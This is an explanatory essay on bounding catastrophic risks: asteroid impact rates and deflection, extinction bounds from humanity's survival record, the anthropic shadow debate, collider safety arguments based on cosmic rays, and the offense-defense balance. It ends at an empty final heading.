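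Nugent and colleagues simulated 5 million objects larger than 140 m over 150 years, and three hit the Earth. For a real population of 22,800, this gives about a 0.9% chance of at least one impact per century. The figure is rough because it is based on only three hits. Nesvorný and colleagues estimate about 4.5% per millennium, roughly half that rate. Nugent and colleagues say that if the known objects are harmless, the catalogue reduces the chance by 38% to 55%, which lowers their estimate to between 0.4% and 0.6% per century. An impact of this size could devastate a region, but it wouldn't threaten humanity's survival.

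The survey lowered the estimated risk because it found that none of the 877 large asteroids was on course for the Earth. If one had been, the same survey would have raised the probability of a disaster to nearly 100%. In terms of the asymmetry argument, the survey comes close to proving the absence of a threat from each well-tracked asteroid over the next century, and it puts a bound on the probability of an impact from the rest.

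### What the surveys could miss

Most of the asteroids that surveys have not yet found are small. Mainzer and colleagues estimate that one that could damage a city arrives between once in a thousand years and several times a century. Ground-based telescopes also cannot see faint objects close to the Sun. An asteroid about 20 m wide came from that direction in 2013 and exploded without warning over Chelyabinsk in Russia. NEO Surveyor will search to within 45 degrees of the Sun, and ESA plans a space telescope called NEOMIR for the mid-2030s to warn of objects that approach from the daytime side.

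Long-period comets are a more serious gap when the concern is extinction. They can be several kilometers wide, the Spaceguard goal did not include them, and they often arrive from the outer solar system with very little warning, according to Universe Today's *The Asteroid Hunter*. The re-detection method doesn't work for them either, because a comet that takes 100,000 years to orbit the Sun won't return in time to be detected again. No catalogue of these comets can therefore approach completeness with current telescopes. Any bound on the risk has to come from how often they have hit in the past or from humanity's survival so far.

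A more troubling possibility is that surveys systematically miss a whole class of objects. Nugent and colleagues call these objects "unknown unknowns", and they use "known unknowns" for undiscovered asteroids on the same kinds of orbits as known ones. They argue that a large hidden class is unlikely because estimates of the impact rate have changed little even though far more asteroids are now known. For example, a 1958 estimate put the yearly chance of an impact by an object larger than 130 m at 4.6 in 100,000, and two recent studies give 4 in 100,000 for objects larger than 140 m.

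The estimates that Nugent and colleagues list agree less closely than this pair, ranging from 1 to 50 in 100,000, so there could still be a modest class of undetected objects. Craters on the Earth and the Moon are better evidence, because anything that hits leaves the same kind of mark whatever its orbit. Mainzer and colleagues note that estimates of the impact rate use both craters and telescope observations. A large class of objects that no telescope had seen would have produced more craters than the known asteroids can explain.

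Nugent and colleagues make an exception for interstellar objects, which come from other stars and pass through the solar system once. They counted two, found in 2017 and 2019. Astronomers spotted a third, the comet 3I/ATLAS, in July 2025, according to CBS News' *Interstellar comet that zoomed past Earth could be oldest and coldest object*. Three discoveries in about eight years suggest that telescopes can now detect some of these objects, but we can infer little from them about how many go unnoticed. The craters also limit how large this risk could be, since interstellar objects have presumably been passing through for billions of years.

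### Finding an asteroid and deflecting it

A survey that finds an asteroid on a collision course gives a warning, but someone still has to prevent the harm. In 2022, NASA's DART mission crashed a spacecraft of about 600 kg into Dimorphos, a moon of an asteroid. Dimorphos is about 150 m wide, and the crash changed its speed by 2.6 millimeters per second, as Nugent and colleagues report.

To turn a head-on collision into a miss, the push has to shift the asteroid by at least the Earth's radius, about 6,400 km. At 2.6 millimeters per second, this takes 78 years. A push along the direction of travel also changes how long each orbit takes. On a nearly circular orbit, this makes the shift build up about three times as fast, so it takes about 26 years. Mainzer and colleagues think even a heavier spacecraft, or several of them, would probably need more than 20 years.

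Larger asteroids are much harder to move. A 1 km wide asteroid has roughly 300 times the mass of Dimorphos if it is made of similar material, so the same crash would change its speed by only about a hundredth of a millimeter per second. Astronomers have catalogued these large asteroids most completely but are least able to deflect them. Finding them early partly makes up for this by giving decades of warning. A long-period comet of the same size would not be found early enough to give that much warning.

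Deflection could also turn a natural threat into an adversarial one. Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro pointed out in 1994 that technology that can push one asteroid away from the Earth could push another toward it. An attacker could then use the catalogue to choose a suitable asteroid. But the attacker would need as large a spacecraft and as many years as the defenders, who could watch the asteroid's orbit change in the meantime.

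## What a long survival record rules out

Even a complete catalogue of asteroids would not cover comets, giant volcanic eruptions, exploding stars, new diseases, or undiscovered natural hazards. Adding up the risk from each known hazard can't set an upper limit on the total, because the list may be incomplete. Humanity's long survival is evidence about all natural hazards, including those not on the list. If together they had a high chance of wiping out humanity in any given year, one of them would probably have done so long ago.

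Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, used this reasoning to estimate how high the yearly chance of extinction from all natural causes could be, given that our species is still here. They left out risks that people create, such as nuclear war.

### From survival to a bound

Suppose this chance is μ every year. The chance of surviving *T* years is then (1 − μ)^*T*, which is very close to e^(−μ*T*) when μ is small. Fossils from Ethiopia show that anatomically modern humans existed about 195,000 years ago, which the paper rounds to 200,000. If μ were 1 in 10,000, humanity would have had about a 1 in 485 million chance of lasting this long. If μ were 1 in 200,000, the chance would have been 37%, and if it were 1 in 100 million, 99.8%. The record makes the first value almost impossible to believe but is compatible with the other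 two.

Where to draw the line is a matter of choice. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues say that the yearly risk is "likely" below 1 in 87,000, the value at which humanity would have had a 10% chance of surviving for 200,000 years. They say it is "almost guaranteed" to be below 1 in 14,000, where that chance falls to one in a million. To check these figures, divide *T* by the natural logarithm of 10, which is 2.3, or of a million, which is 13.8. The results are about 87,000 and 14,500. (The rule of three is the same calculation with a 5% chance, and gives 1 in 67,000.)

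A longer record gives a lower bound.

| Record | Years | Yearly risk with a 10% chance of such a record | Yearly risk with a one-in-a-million chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Homo sapiens*, fossils from Ethiopia | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| *Homo sapiens*, fossils from Morocco | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| Since the split from Neanderthals | 588,000 | 1 in 255,000 | 1 in 43,000 |
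| The genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

The last row is the easiest to misread, because the record of the genus *Homo* continued even though several of its species, including the Neanderthals, died out. The problem is obvious over a longer record. Every living species has an unbroken line of ancestors going back nearly 4 billion years, so the same formula would put its yearly risk of extinction below 1 in 1.7 billion. Yet more than 99% of the species that have ever existed are extinct.

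The probability that the bound is wrong depends on what was plausible beforehand, so the 10% and one-in-a-million figures don't measure that either. The 200,000-year record is about a million times more likely if the yearly risk is 1 in 100 million than if it is 1 in 14,000. Someone who initially thought the higher risk was a thousand times as likely as the lower one should therefore now think it is a thousand times less likely.

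### Other species and known hazards

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues compared their bounds with the record of other species, which we can study whether or not those species survived. *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years and *Homo habilis* about 700,000. The median for hominins (humans and their extinct relatives) is about 620,000 years, or 970,000 after correcting for sampling bias in the fossil record. If the yearly extinction risk μ is constant, half of all species die out within 0.69/μ years, so a median of 620,000 years corresponds to a yearly risk of about 1 in 900,000.

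For mammals, the highest estimate in the paper is 1.8 extinctions per million species per year, or about 1 in 560,000. All these rates are well below 1 in 87,000, as expected if that bound is sound. But the highest mammal estimate is above the bound of 1 in 870,000 from the whole genus, so it doesn't support that bound.

The bound would be wrong if a natural disaster that kills everyone were known to happen more often than it allows. Asteroids more than 5 km wide hit the Earth about once in 6 million years, which is rare enough to fit the bound. Volcanic eruptions that throw out more than 1,000 cubic kilometers of material are harder to reconcile with it, because one estimate is that they happen every 17,000 years. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues write that this rate exceeds even their most cautious bound, but it is slightly lower than that bound, which is once in 14,000 years. The rate is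 still far higher than their bound of once in 87,000 years.

The bound therefore holds only if people usually survive such eruptions, and there is good evidence that they do. The most severe eruption of the last 2 million years, at Toba on Sumatra, happened 74,000 years ago. Archaeologists have found that communities in South Africa thrived before and after it. Most great ape populations also show no sharp drop at the time, with the possible exceptions of Sumatran orangutans and eastern chimpanzees. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, 2025) reports that volcanologists doubt a single eruption could cause human extinction.

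### The anthropic shadow

The main objection is that people could only find a record of survival, because if humanity had died out 50,000 years ago, no one would be here to calculate the risk. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, argue that the long survival of life on Earth therefore gives a false sense of security. They write that cosmic disasters might still sterilize a typical region of space every 10,000 years, and our planet might have been extremely lucky.

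*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) calculates how much a survival record can understate a risk. The "anthropic shadow" is the set of histories that leave nobody to study them. Suppose a planet has a 50% chance of a giant eruption in a million years, and its people have a 10% chance of surviving one. Out of 200 such planets, 100 have no eruption and 100 have one, which people survive on 10 planets. Of the 110 planets that still have people, only 10, or 1 in 11, have an eruption in their past. The true chance was 1 in 2, or 5.5 times as high.

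Ćirković and colleagues say this objection applies mainly to risk estimates based on the Earth's own past. Astronomers can count asteroids and see stars explode in other galaxies, so their estimates depend much less on our having survived.

The example with 200 planets assumes that we know the true chance of an eruption. To see what people should conclude when they don't know it, we can compare two possible worlds. The chance of an eruption in each period is 1 in 2 in the violent world and 1 in 11 in the calm one. In both, people have a 10% chance of surviving each eruption. Our planet has come through 11 periods with one eruption, and we want to know which world we are in.

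On average, survivors in the violent world find exactly one eruption in 11 periods, while those in the calm world find only about one in 100 periods. Our record therefore looks typical of survivors in the violent world. But very few planets survive there, as we can see by starting with a million planets in each world.

| After 11 periods | Violent world | Calm world |
|---|---|---|
| Planets with survivors | 1,393 | 391,000 |
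| Planets with survivors and exactly one eruption | 537 | 38,600 |
| Share of surviving planets with exactly one eruption | 39% | 10% |

The second row favors the calm world by 72 to 1, while the third favors the violent world by about 4 to 1. The third row is calculated on the assumption that there are survivors, so it measures only how typical their record is. The second also includes survival itself as evidence. The dispute over the anthropic shadow is largely about which of these rows to use.

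### How much the shadow could change the bound

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested how much difference the objection could make. They assumed that a young species can't study its own past until it has gone through some further step, such as the invention of language or science. They then recalculated the bounds, taking it as given that humanity survived long enough to reach that step.

In the first model, the step happens by chance and is equally likely in every year. The rarer the step, the stronger the bias, up to a limit. As the yearly chance of the step approaches zero, e^(−μ*T*) becomes (1 + μ*T*)e^(−μ*T*). The bound of 1 in 87,000 then rises to about 1 in 51,000, and the bound of 1 in 14,000 to about 1 in 12,000.

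The bias stays small because species that succeed despite a high risk of extinction have to do so quickly. Suppose that extinction typically comes after 1,000 years and the step takes a million years on average. Nearly every species dies out before completing the step. The few that succeed do so after about 1,000 years on average, because hardly any last much longer. When they study their past, they find a short record. Even among these species, a record of 200,000 years would be extremely unlikely.

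If a species needs several such steps, each one adds about 1/μ years to the typical survivor's record, where μ is the yearly risk. At a yearly risk of 1 in 14,000, a 200,000-year record would be unsurprising only if the species needed more than a dozen steps.

The test fails if the step always takes a fixed time. If no species could do science before it was 200,000 years old, every species that did science would have a record at least that long, however dangerous its world. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find this implausible. With a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000, a species would have only a 1 in 485 million chance of lasting 200,000 years (the paper gives 1 in 200 million, apparently a slip). To prefer this explanation, we'd have to think developing science early was even less likely than that. They also point out that artwork and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa as early as 164,000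 years ago, more than 100,000 years before they became widespread in Europe and western Asia. This suggests the pace of cultural development can vary a great deal, although making art requires much less knowledge than dating fossils.

### Critics of the shadow

The Oxford philosopher Teruji Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that no correction is necessary. In his view, what we should believe depends on the evidence we have, even if we couldn't have had different evidence. He imagines Jill, who lives safely on Mars and studies the Earth. Jill could have found that everyone on Earth had died, so nobody would accuse her of bias when she treats our survival as a sign that the Earth is fairly safe. Jack, who lives on Earth, knows everything about its history that Jill knows. The only difference is that he is Jack and she is Jill, which isn't evidence about volcanoes,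 so Jack can draw the same conclusion as Jill.

Jack and Jill should therefore both use the second row of the table. Each number in that row includes the 10% chance of surviving the one eruption, so this factor cancels when we compare the two worlds, and we can treat the eruptions like coin tosses. The same is true of a formula in *Anthropic Shadow* itself, where the part that depends on the disaster rate α, for *k* disasters in *N* periods, is α^*k*(1 − α)^(*N*−*k*), as it is for a coin that lands heads *k* times in *N* tosses.

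Thomas makes the same criticism of the test by Snyder-Beattie and colleagues. The test assumes that humanity survived long enough to do science, but that survival is itself strong evidence of a low risk. Once he includes this evidence, every model gives the original bounds, even the fixed-time model. If science does take 200,000 years to develop, we learned that from fossils and archaeology, and it means our ancestors survived 200,000 dangerous years.

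A defender of the shadow can reply that Jill's planet was picked out in advance, while we were bound to find ourselves on some planet with survivors. If the universe is large enough, both the violent world and the calm world contain planets with exactly our record, so knowing that somebody has it doesn't tell us which world is real. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether our own existence should make us favor a world with more observers. Thomas admits that his analysis depends on a contentious choice here, to trust known chances as we do with coins.

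His position has other supporters. The online essay *Against Anthropic Shadow* also concludes that the simple estimate is probably fine, though its author admits there is a high chance of having missed something, because so many smart people accept the shadow. *Please Do Anthropics with Actual Math* attacks a popular version of the shadow argument, which holds that getting through the Cold War without a nuclear war is evidence of nothing. If one theory gave humanity a 1% chance of getting through and another gave it 99%, on Thomas's view our survival favors the second theory by 99 to 1.

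The older view persists in *Revisiting the Fermi Paradox* (2026), which holds that life's survival on Earth allows no meaningful deduction about how probable that survival was. The paper then assumes that complete extinction is improbable, partly because life survived several mass extinctions, so it makes the kind of deduction it had ruled out.

The dispute has a limited effect on the extinction bound. Thomas would leave the figure at 1 in 87,000, and the first model of Snyder-Beattie and colleagues raises it to at most 1 in 51,000. Only someone who both accepts the shadow and thinks science could not have developed much earlier has reason to reject the bound altogether.

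### Hazards that have changed

A more serious limit is the assumption that the risk is constant. If it varied, the bounds still apply to its average over the whole period, but this average can hide a recent increase. Suppose a new extinction risk of 1 in 1,000 a year appeared a century ago. Humanity would have had a 90% chance of surviving it so far, and it would have raised the average yearly risk over 200,000 years by only 1 in 2 million.

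Natural pandemics are the best test of what a long survival record rules out. For most of the last 200,000 years, people lived in small, scattered groups, and a disease that killed everyone in one valley might never have reached the next. Today an infected traveler can cross the world in a day. Manheim (2018) argues in *Questioning Estimates of Natural Pandemic Risk* that the risk of very large natural pandemics is more uncertain than the historical record suggests, partly because earlier analyses neglected changes in the causes of that risk.

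Diseases that European colonists brought to the Americas killed 90% of the indigenous population, according to research that ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite. The people there had lived for thousands of years without those diseases, so they could not have learned of the danger from their own long survival.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues use the survival record to calculate that if natural disease now had a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of causing extinction, modern conditions must have made it at least 14 times as dangerous as before by their most cautious bound, or 870 times by their tightest. Anyone who proposes such a high risk therefore has to explain the increase. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins know of no credible account of how a natural pandemic could be the main cause of human extinction. Such a pandemic would have to reach nearly everyone and kill or sterilize almost all of them.

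Direct estimates of the risk are little more than informed guesses. At a 2008 conference in Oxford, the median guess was a 0.05% chance that a natural pandemic would cause extinction by 2100, as Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017) report in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*. That is about 1 in 180,000 a year, which is below the bound of 1 in 87,000 but nearly five times the bound from the whole genus. The same participants put the risk from engineered pandemics at 2%.

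Modern conditions could make other natural hazards worse too. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues mention that a country could mistake a small asteroid for a nuclear attack and fire its own missiles in response. Baum (2023), in *Assessing Natural Global Catastrophic Risks*, concludes that deep human history gives little insight into the present risk of global catastrophe from natural hazards. He considers the collapse of civilization as well as extinction, and early humans had no power grids or global food trade to lose. But billions of people now live across the world, with stored food and medicine, so many natural hazards are probably less likely to kill everyone than they were 100,000 years ago.

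### New technology and deliberate attack

The bound doesn't apply to new technology. Nuclear weapons have existed for 81 years, and by the rule of three, surviving that long rules out only yearly extinction risks above about 3.7%. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues have to rely on guesses to compare such risks with natural ones. President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 between one in three and even. If a nuclear war had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing extinction, his odds imply a risk of at least 1 in 3,000 that year, more than four times their most cautious bound for all natural causes.

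The record gives even less information about deliberate attack, because an attacker can look for a method that humanity has never faced. For almost all of the last 200,000 years, nobody had the means to kill everyone, so our survival can't show how often people with the means would try.

### From one year to a million

A low bound on yearly risk can also allow a high total risk over a long period. The table shows the highest total risk each bound allows if the yearly risk stays constant.

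| Yearly bound | Over a century | Over 10,000 years | Over a million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 14,000 | 0.7% | 51% | nearly 100% |
| 1 in 87,000 | 0.11% | 11% | 99.999% |
| 1 in 870,000 | 0.011% | 1.1% | 68% |

These figures are upper limits, and the true risk may be far lower. But a 200,000-year record can't show that the risk is lower, because a species with a good chance of surviving that long may still have almost no chance of surviving a million years. The record is reassuring about natural hazards over the next century, but to be equally confident about the next million years, a defender would need other evidence or a way to keep reducing the risk.

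## Ruling out accelerator disasters from what nature has already done

Humanity's survival record is weak evidence about new technology, but some new technology only repeats what nature has been doing for billions of years. Particle accelerators are the best example. They bring particles close to the speed of light and smash them together, which concentrates a lot of energy in a tiny space. The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) opened at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York in 2000, and the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) started up at CERN, near Geneva, in 2008. Before each opening, some people feared that the collisions could destroy the Earth in one of three ways:

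- A strangelet, a hypothetical lump of matter rich in particles called strange quarks, might turn every atomic nucleus it absorbed into more strange matter.
- A microscopic black hole might sink into the Earth and absorb it from the inside.
- Vacuum decay might begin, in which empty space drops to a state of lower energy and a bubble of the new state expands at the speed of light, destroying everything it reaches.

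### Counting nature's collisions

Cosmic rays are fast particles from space, mostly protons, that constantly hit the Earth and every other astronomical body. *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008) compares them with the LHC, which was designed to collide protons at 7 TeV each. A cosmic ray needs about 100,000 TeV to produce an equivalent collision with a stationary proton.

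A cosmic ray this energetic hits a given square centimeter of the Earth's surface only about once in 600,000 years. But the Earth has 5 × 10^18 square centimeters of surface and is 4.5 billion years old, so more than 3 × 10^22 of them have hit it. The LHC's two main detectors were each expected to record about 10^17 collisions. Cosmic rays have therefore produced the equivalent of the LHC's whole program about 100,000 times on the Earth and about a billion times on the Sun. For all the stars in the visible universe, the figure is about 10^31.

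As with clean tests, *N* natural collisions without a disaster limit the chance of disaster per collision to roughly 1/*N*, so a machine that makes *n* similar collisions has a total risk of at most about *n*/*N*. Jaffe, Busza and colleagues applied this to vacuum decay in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*. RHIC's experimenters expected about 2 × 10^11 collisions between gold nuclei in ten years. Iron nuclei in cosmic rays have collided at similar energies about 10^47 times, close enough for any resulting bubble to have reached us by now. The risk is therefore below 2 × 10^−36. Nuclei as heavy as gold are much rarer in cosmic rays, and counting only those raises the limit to 2 × 10^−26.

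Like the survival record, this argument doesn't need a list of things that could go wrong, because it covers any mechanism that the natural collisions would also have set off. A machine's own record is much weaker evidence. The LHC has been doing research since 2010, and 16 years without a disaster rule out only yearly risks above about 17%.

### Fast debris and slow debris

Two accelerator beams that meet head-on can leave a new particle almost at rest, just as the wreckage stays where it is when two identical cars collide head-on at the same speed. A cosmic ray that hits the Earth or the Moon is more like a moving car that hits a parked one and pushes the wreckage forward, and it drives the new particle onward at nearly the speed of light. This difference matters because some objects might be dangerous only when they are slow.

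In *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999) explained why this matters for strangelets. Below about a tenth of the speed of light, a strangelet has a fair chance of surviving a collision with a nucleus. A faster one would almost certainly break into harmless fragments before coming to rest. The Moon has no atmosphere and plenty of iron in its surface, so heavy nuclei have been colliding there for billions of years, but any strangelets those collisions made might all have been too fast to survive.

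Jaffe and colleagues thought it more realistic that a small share would have been slow enough. They then used the Moon's survival to calculate how high the risk over RHIC's lifetime could be. That limit depends on which natural collisions count as equivalent to RHIC's.

| Collisions on the Moon that count as equivalent | Highest risk over RHIC's lifetime |
|---|---|
| Iron with iron, at the energy of an older accelerator | 2 in 100 billion |
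| Gold with iron, at the older accelerator's energy | 2 in a million |
| Iron with iron, at RHIC's energy | 1 in 100,000 |
| Gold with iron, at RHIC's energy | no limit |

They favored the top row because theory suggests that strangelets form more easily at lower energies and that iron is heavy enough. But someone who insists on a close match to RHIC gets no reassurance from the Moon.

Dar and colleagues studied cosmic rays of nearly equal energy that occasionally meet head-on in space, because these collisions leave slow debris. A strangelet made this way would drift until the gas around it formed a star. It would then convert the star into strange matter, releasing at least as much energy as a supernova. A typical galaxy has no more than about five supernovae in a thousand years, and Dar and colleagues assumed that strangelets cause at most half of them. This limits the chance of a dangerous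 strangelet to 1 in 10^19 per collision, or 2 in 100 million over ten years at RHIC.

This argument also has a gap, because a strangelet might last longer than a ten-millionth of a second but decay long before a star could form around it. It would be harmless in space, but at RHIC it would have time to come to rest and start growing. Jaffe and colleagues considered this scenario highly contrived, but conceded that no purely observational limit holds under every assumption. In *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* (2000), the Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent described loopholes in the observational limits, but noted that they do not affect the theoretical case against strangelets.

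That theoretical case is strong. A dangerous strangelet would have to be stable, survive at a very small size and have a negative charge, and physicists consider each unlikely. It would also have to form in a collision far too hot for it, which Ellis and colleagues compare to making an ice cube in a furnace. RHIC's measurements later fitted a thermal model of these collisions well, at a temperature of about 1.6 trillion degrees.

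### Black holes and dense stars

According to general relativity, gravity between two protons is far too weak for the LHC to make a black hole. But in some theories with extra dimensions of space, gravity becomes much stronger at very short distances. Any black holes should still evaporate almost instantly, as Stephen Hawking calculated in the 1970s, but no experiment has directly detected this effect. In *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes* (2008), Giddings and Mangano therefore worked out what would happen if black holes did not evaporate.

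Most of these black holes would start with an electric charge. Matter slows charged objects, so the Earth would stop those with masses up to about 7 TeV, and the Sun would stop heavier ones. Cosmic rays would therefore have left black holes in both long ago, and both have survived. A neutral black hole, though, would interact only through gravity. One made by a cosmic ray would hit roughly one particle as it passed through the Earth, and even the Sun would not stop it. The LHC, however, might make a few neutral ones slow enough for the Earth's gravity to hold.

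White dwarfs and neutron stars solve this problem. They are dead stars so dense that a teaspoonful of a white dwarf would weigh tons on Earth. This density lets them stop even fast, neutral black holes, which would then consume the star. Astronomers can see many of these stars that are more than a billion years old.

Giddings and Mangano showed that black holes that grow too slowly to have destroyed these stars by now would also grow too slowly to threaten the Earth. The growth rate depends mainly on the distance at which extra dimensions start to strengthen gravity. If this distance is less than about 20 nanometers, a black hole inside the Earth could not grow significantly within the lifetime of the solar system. Black holes made by cosmic rays would already have destroyed stars that we can still see if the distance were more than about 1.5 nanometers. These two ranges cover every possible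 distance, so the Earth is safe in either case. The calculation is cautious because it assumes the fastest possible growth inside the Earth and the slowest possible growth inside the dense stars.

Each more powerful machine needs a new comparison, since cosmic rays become rarer as their energy rises. *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production at future 100 TeV collider* (Sokolov and Pshirkov, 2016) repeats the analysis for a proposed collider with about seven times the LHC's design energy. The LHC also collides lead nuclei, at about 30 times the energy of RHIC's gold nuclei. Dar and colleagues found their limit on the strangelet risk to be about 50,000 times weaker for these collisions, which works out at roughly 1 in 10,000 a year. They recommended improving the limit or relying more on theory.

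### What the Earth's late formation shows

Vacuum decay is an extreme case of the anthropic shadow. A bubble of decayed vacuum expands at the speed of light, so nobody can see a region it has destroyed. Every observer therefore sees an intact universe, however often bubbles form.

Tegmark and Bostrom used the date when the Earth formed as evidence that vacuum decay is rare. Suppose that equal numbers of habitable planets formed 5 billion and 9 billion years after the Big Bang, and that observers take equally long to evolve on both. Suppose also that vacuum decay destroys regions at an average rate of once per billion years. Regions with late planets have to survive 4 billion years longer before observers evolve there, so there should be e^4, or about 55, observers on early planets for each one on a late planet. The Earth formed about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang, which would be surprisingly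 late if vacuum decay were common.

Using an estimate of when habitable planets formed, they concluded with 99.9% confidence that such a catastrophe happens less than once in 1.1 billion years. They also relied on Jaffe and colleagues' estimate that nature would trigger accelerator-type disasters at least a thousand times as often as accelerators would. Together, these figures imply that the risk from accelerators is at most about 10^−12 a year.

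Kent replied in *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date* that the formation date is useless for assessing most hazards. If a planet is at risk only once it exists, early and late planets are equally likely to last long enough for observers to evolve. Vacuum decay is different because it would also destroy the region where a planet would have formed. In the extended version of their paper, Tegmark and Bostrom use the formation date only for vacuum decay. For black holes and strangelets, they point out that the other planets are intact and that many stars are more than 10 billion years old. Kent also noted that under the most cautious assumptions, natural collisions outnumber accelerator collisions by only ten to one, which would weaken the limit on accelerator risk a hundredfold.

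### How small the risk has to be

Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, multiplied a risk of 2 in 100 million by the world's population, then about 6 billion, and got 120 expected deaths. The limit of 1 in 100,000 from the Moon allows 60,000 expected deaths. Kent doubted that the government would have authorized RHIC if it had been certain to kill exactly 120 people, and argued that a small chance of killing everyone is at least as bad as the certain death of the expected number of people.

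He also used British safety rules for nuclear waste, which he read as allowing at most a one-in-a-million risk per year of killing about five people. By the same standard, the acceptable risk of killing all 6 billion people is about 10^−15 a year. If 10 billion people at a time could live on the Earth for another billion years, each for a century, extinction would also prevent about 10^17 future lives. Counting those lives lowers the acceptable risk to about 10^−22 a year.

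One could reply that people already live with a risk of about 10^−8 a year from 10 km asteroids, or that physics research might save more lives than it endangers. Kent accepts that benefits can justify some risk, but says that supporters of the research should then call the risk worth taking, not negligible. His standard is difficult to meet with observations alone. But the figures from the Moon and the supernovae are upper limits on a risk that may be zero, so someone with good theoretical reasons to expect no disaster doesn't need the observational limit to be as low as Kent's standard.

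Physicists have misread these limits too. Dar and colleagues wrote that RHIC could run safely for 500 million years. Kent pointed out that their limit is compatible with a high probability of disaster during such a run, which works out to 63%.

### When the safety argument is wrong

All these limits rely on theories, models and calculations that could contain mistakes. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that when a calculated risk is tiny, the chance of a mistake can matter more than the result. Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the safety argument is sound. A report that puts the risk at one in a billion gives only P(X|A), the probability of X if A is true. The total probability is

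P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A).

Suppose that there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and that if it is, the chance of catastrophe is also one in a thousand. Then

P(X) = 10^−9 × 0.999 + 10^−3 × 10^−3, or about 1.001 × 10^−6.

This is a thousand times the reported risk. Even if the reported risk were zero, the total would still be one in a million.

A one in a thousand chance of a flaw is not especially pessimistic, since the supernova argument takes about 30 steps, and a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step gives a total of 0.3%, three times as high. RHIC had been running for five years when Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out that its safety case did not account for observer selection. Jaffe and colleagues had dismissed black holes partly because they expected gravity to be far too weak to create them in any foreseeable accelerator, but by 2001 other physicists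 were discussing how the LHC might do so. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), physicists changed their safety arguments more than once as new theories undermined the earlier arguments.

It is much harder to estimate how likely a catastrophe would be if the safety argument were flawed. If that probability were one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the total risk would be only about two in a billion. Ord and colleagues admit that nobody knows what number to use, but think that anyone who chooses a very low one has to justify it. A very low number can be justified for black holes, because a mistake by Giddings and Mangano about white dwarfs would not make black holes any less likely to evaporate.

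This is why independent arguments help. If two arguments each have an independent one in a thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. In the example, the risk due to flawed arguments then drops from one in a million to one in a billion.

In practice, safety arguments are rarely independent, which can strengthen or weaken the overall case. A black hole would lose its charge through a process very similar to the one that makes it evaporate. If physicists are wrong about evaporation, a black hole would probably keep its charge, and the survival of the Earth and the Sun would show that it is harmless. But an error in the number of high-energy cosmic rays would weaken both the argument from the Earth and the Sun and the one from dense stars. Ord and colleagues recommend having separate groups repeat the calculations and a "red" team try to show that the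 experiment is dangerous.

### Experiments that nature has not run

Before the first atomic bomb test in 1945, physicists at Los Alamos considered whether a nuclear explosion could set off a chain reaction in the atmosphere. They had no natural nuclear explosions in air to study, so they had to rely on calculation, and correctly concluded that it would not. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, reportedly said later that he would have stopped the test if the chance had been more than three in a million. According to Kent, Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem, thought Compton had made this number up.

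Another calculation about nuclear weapons went badly wrong. In 1954, the Castle Bravo test released 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8, because the designers had left out a reaction involving lithium-7. The fallout killed a Japanese fisherman, as Ord and colleagues report. The designers were experts and knew the stakes were high, but they had no natural example that could have revealed the mistake.

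Like the survival record, the limits from Tegmark and Bostrom do not generally cover new technology, such as engineered microbes. Nature has produced enormous numbers of viruses without wiping out humanity, but that is poor evidence that a designed virus could not do so. Evolution usually changes a virus in small steps, and every version has to spread well enough to leave descendants. Someone who designs a virus can skip the intermediate versions and may reach one that evolution never would.

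## How the offense-defense balance shifts as both sides spend more

Someone who designs a virus can study the defenses against it and spend more when the defenders do, so the danger they pose depends on what both sides spend. The offense-defense balance is how much an attacker must spend, relative to a defender, to have a given chance of success.

### What the balance measures

The political scientist Robert Jervis made the idea of an offense-defense balance influential in 1978. According to Fearon's *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648* (1997), he argued that countries compete more fiercely for security when attacking is cheap and effective. Glaser and Kaufmann's *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* (1998) defined the balance as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. If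 it takes $3 million of attacking forces to beat $1 million of defending forces, the balance is 3 to 1 and favors the defense.

The defender may still lose, because an attacker with $4 million would win at that ratio. The balance also differs from how often attacks happen. *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War* (Van Evera, 1998) argues that war is far more likely when conquest is easy. Fearon suggested that easy conquest might also make a war's outcome less predictable and so deter cautious leaders. In the model from *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (Trager, 2024), the worst case is a moderate advantage for offense. Countries then spend heavily to deter attacks, and the wars that do break out are long and destructive.

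Critics objected that scholars had not agreed on a definition of the balance and that nobody could measure it. Glaser and Kaufmann wrote their article to answer both objections, but the dispute continued and has since spread to computer security. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists definitions based on damage, coercion, difficulty and efficiency. It concludes that asking which side the balance favors is probably less useful than asking how AI will shift it.

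### What happens when both budgets grow

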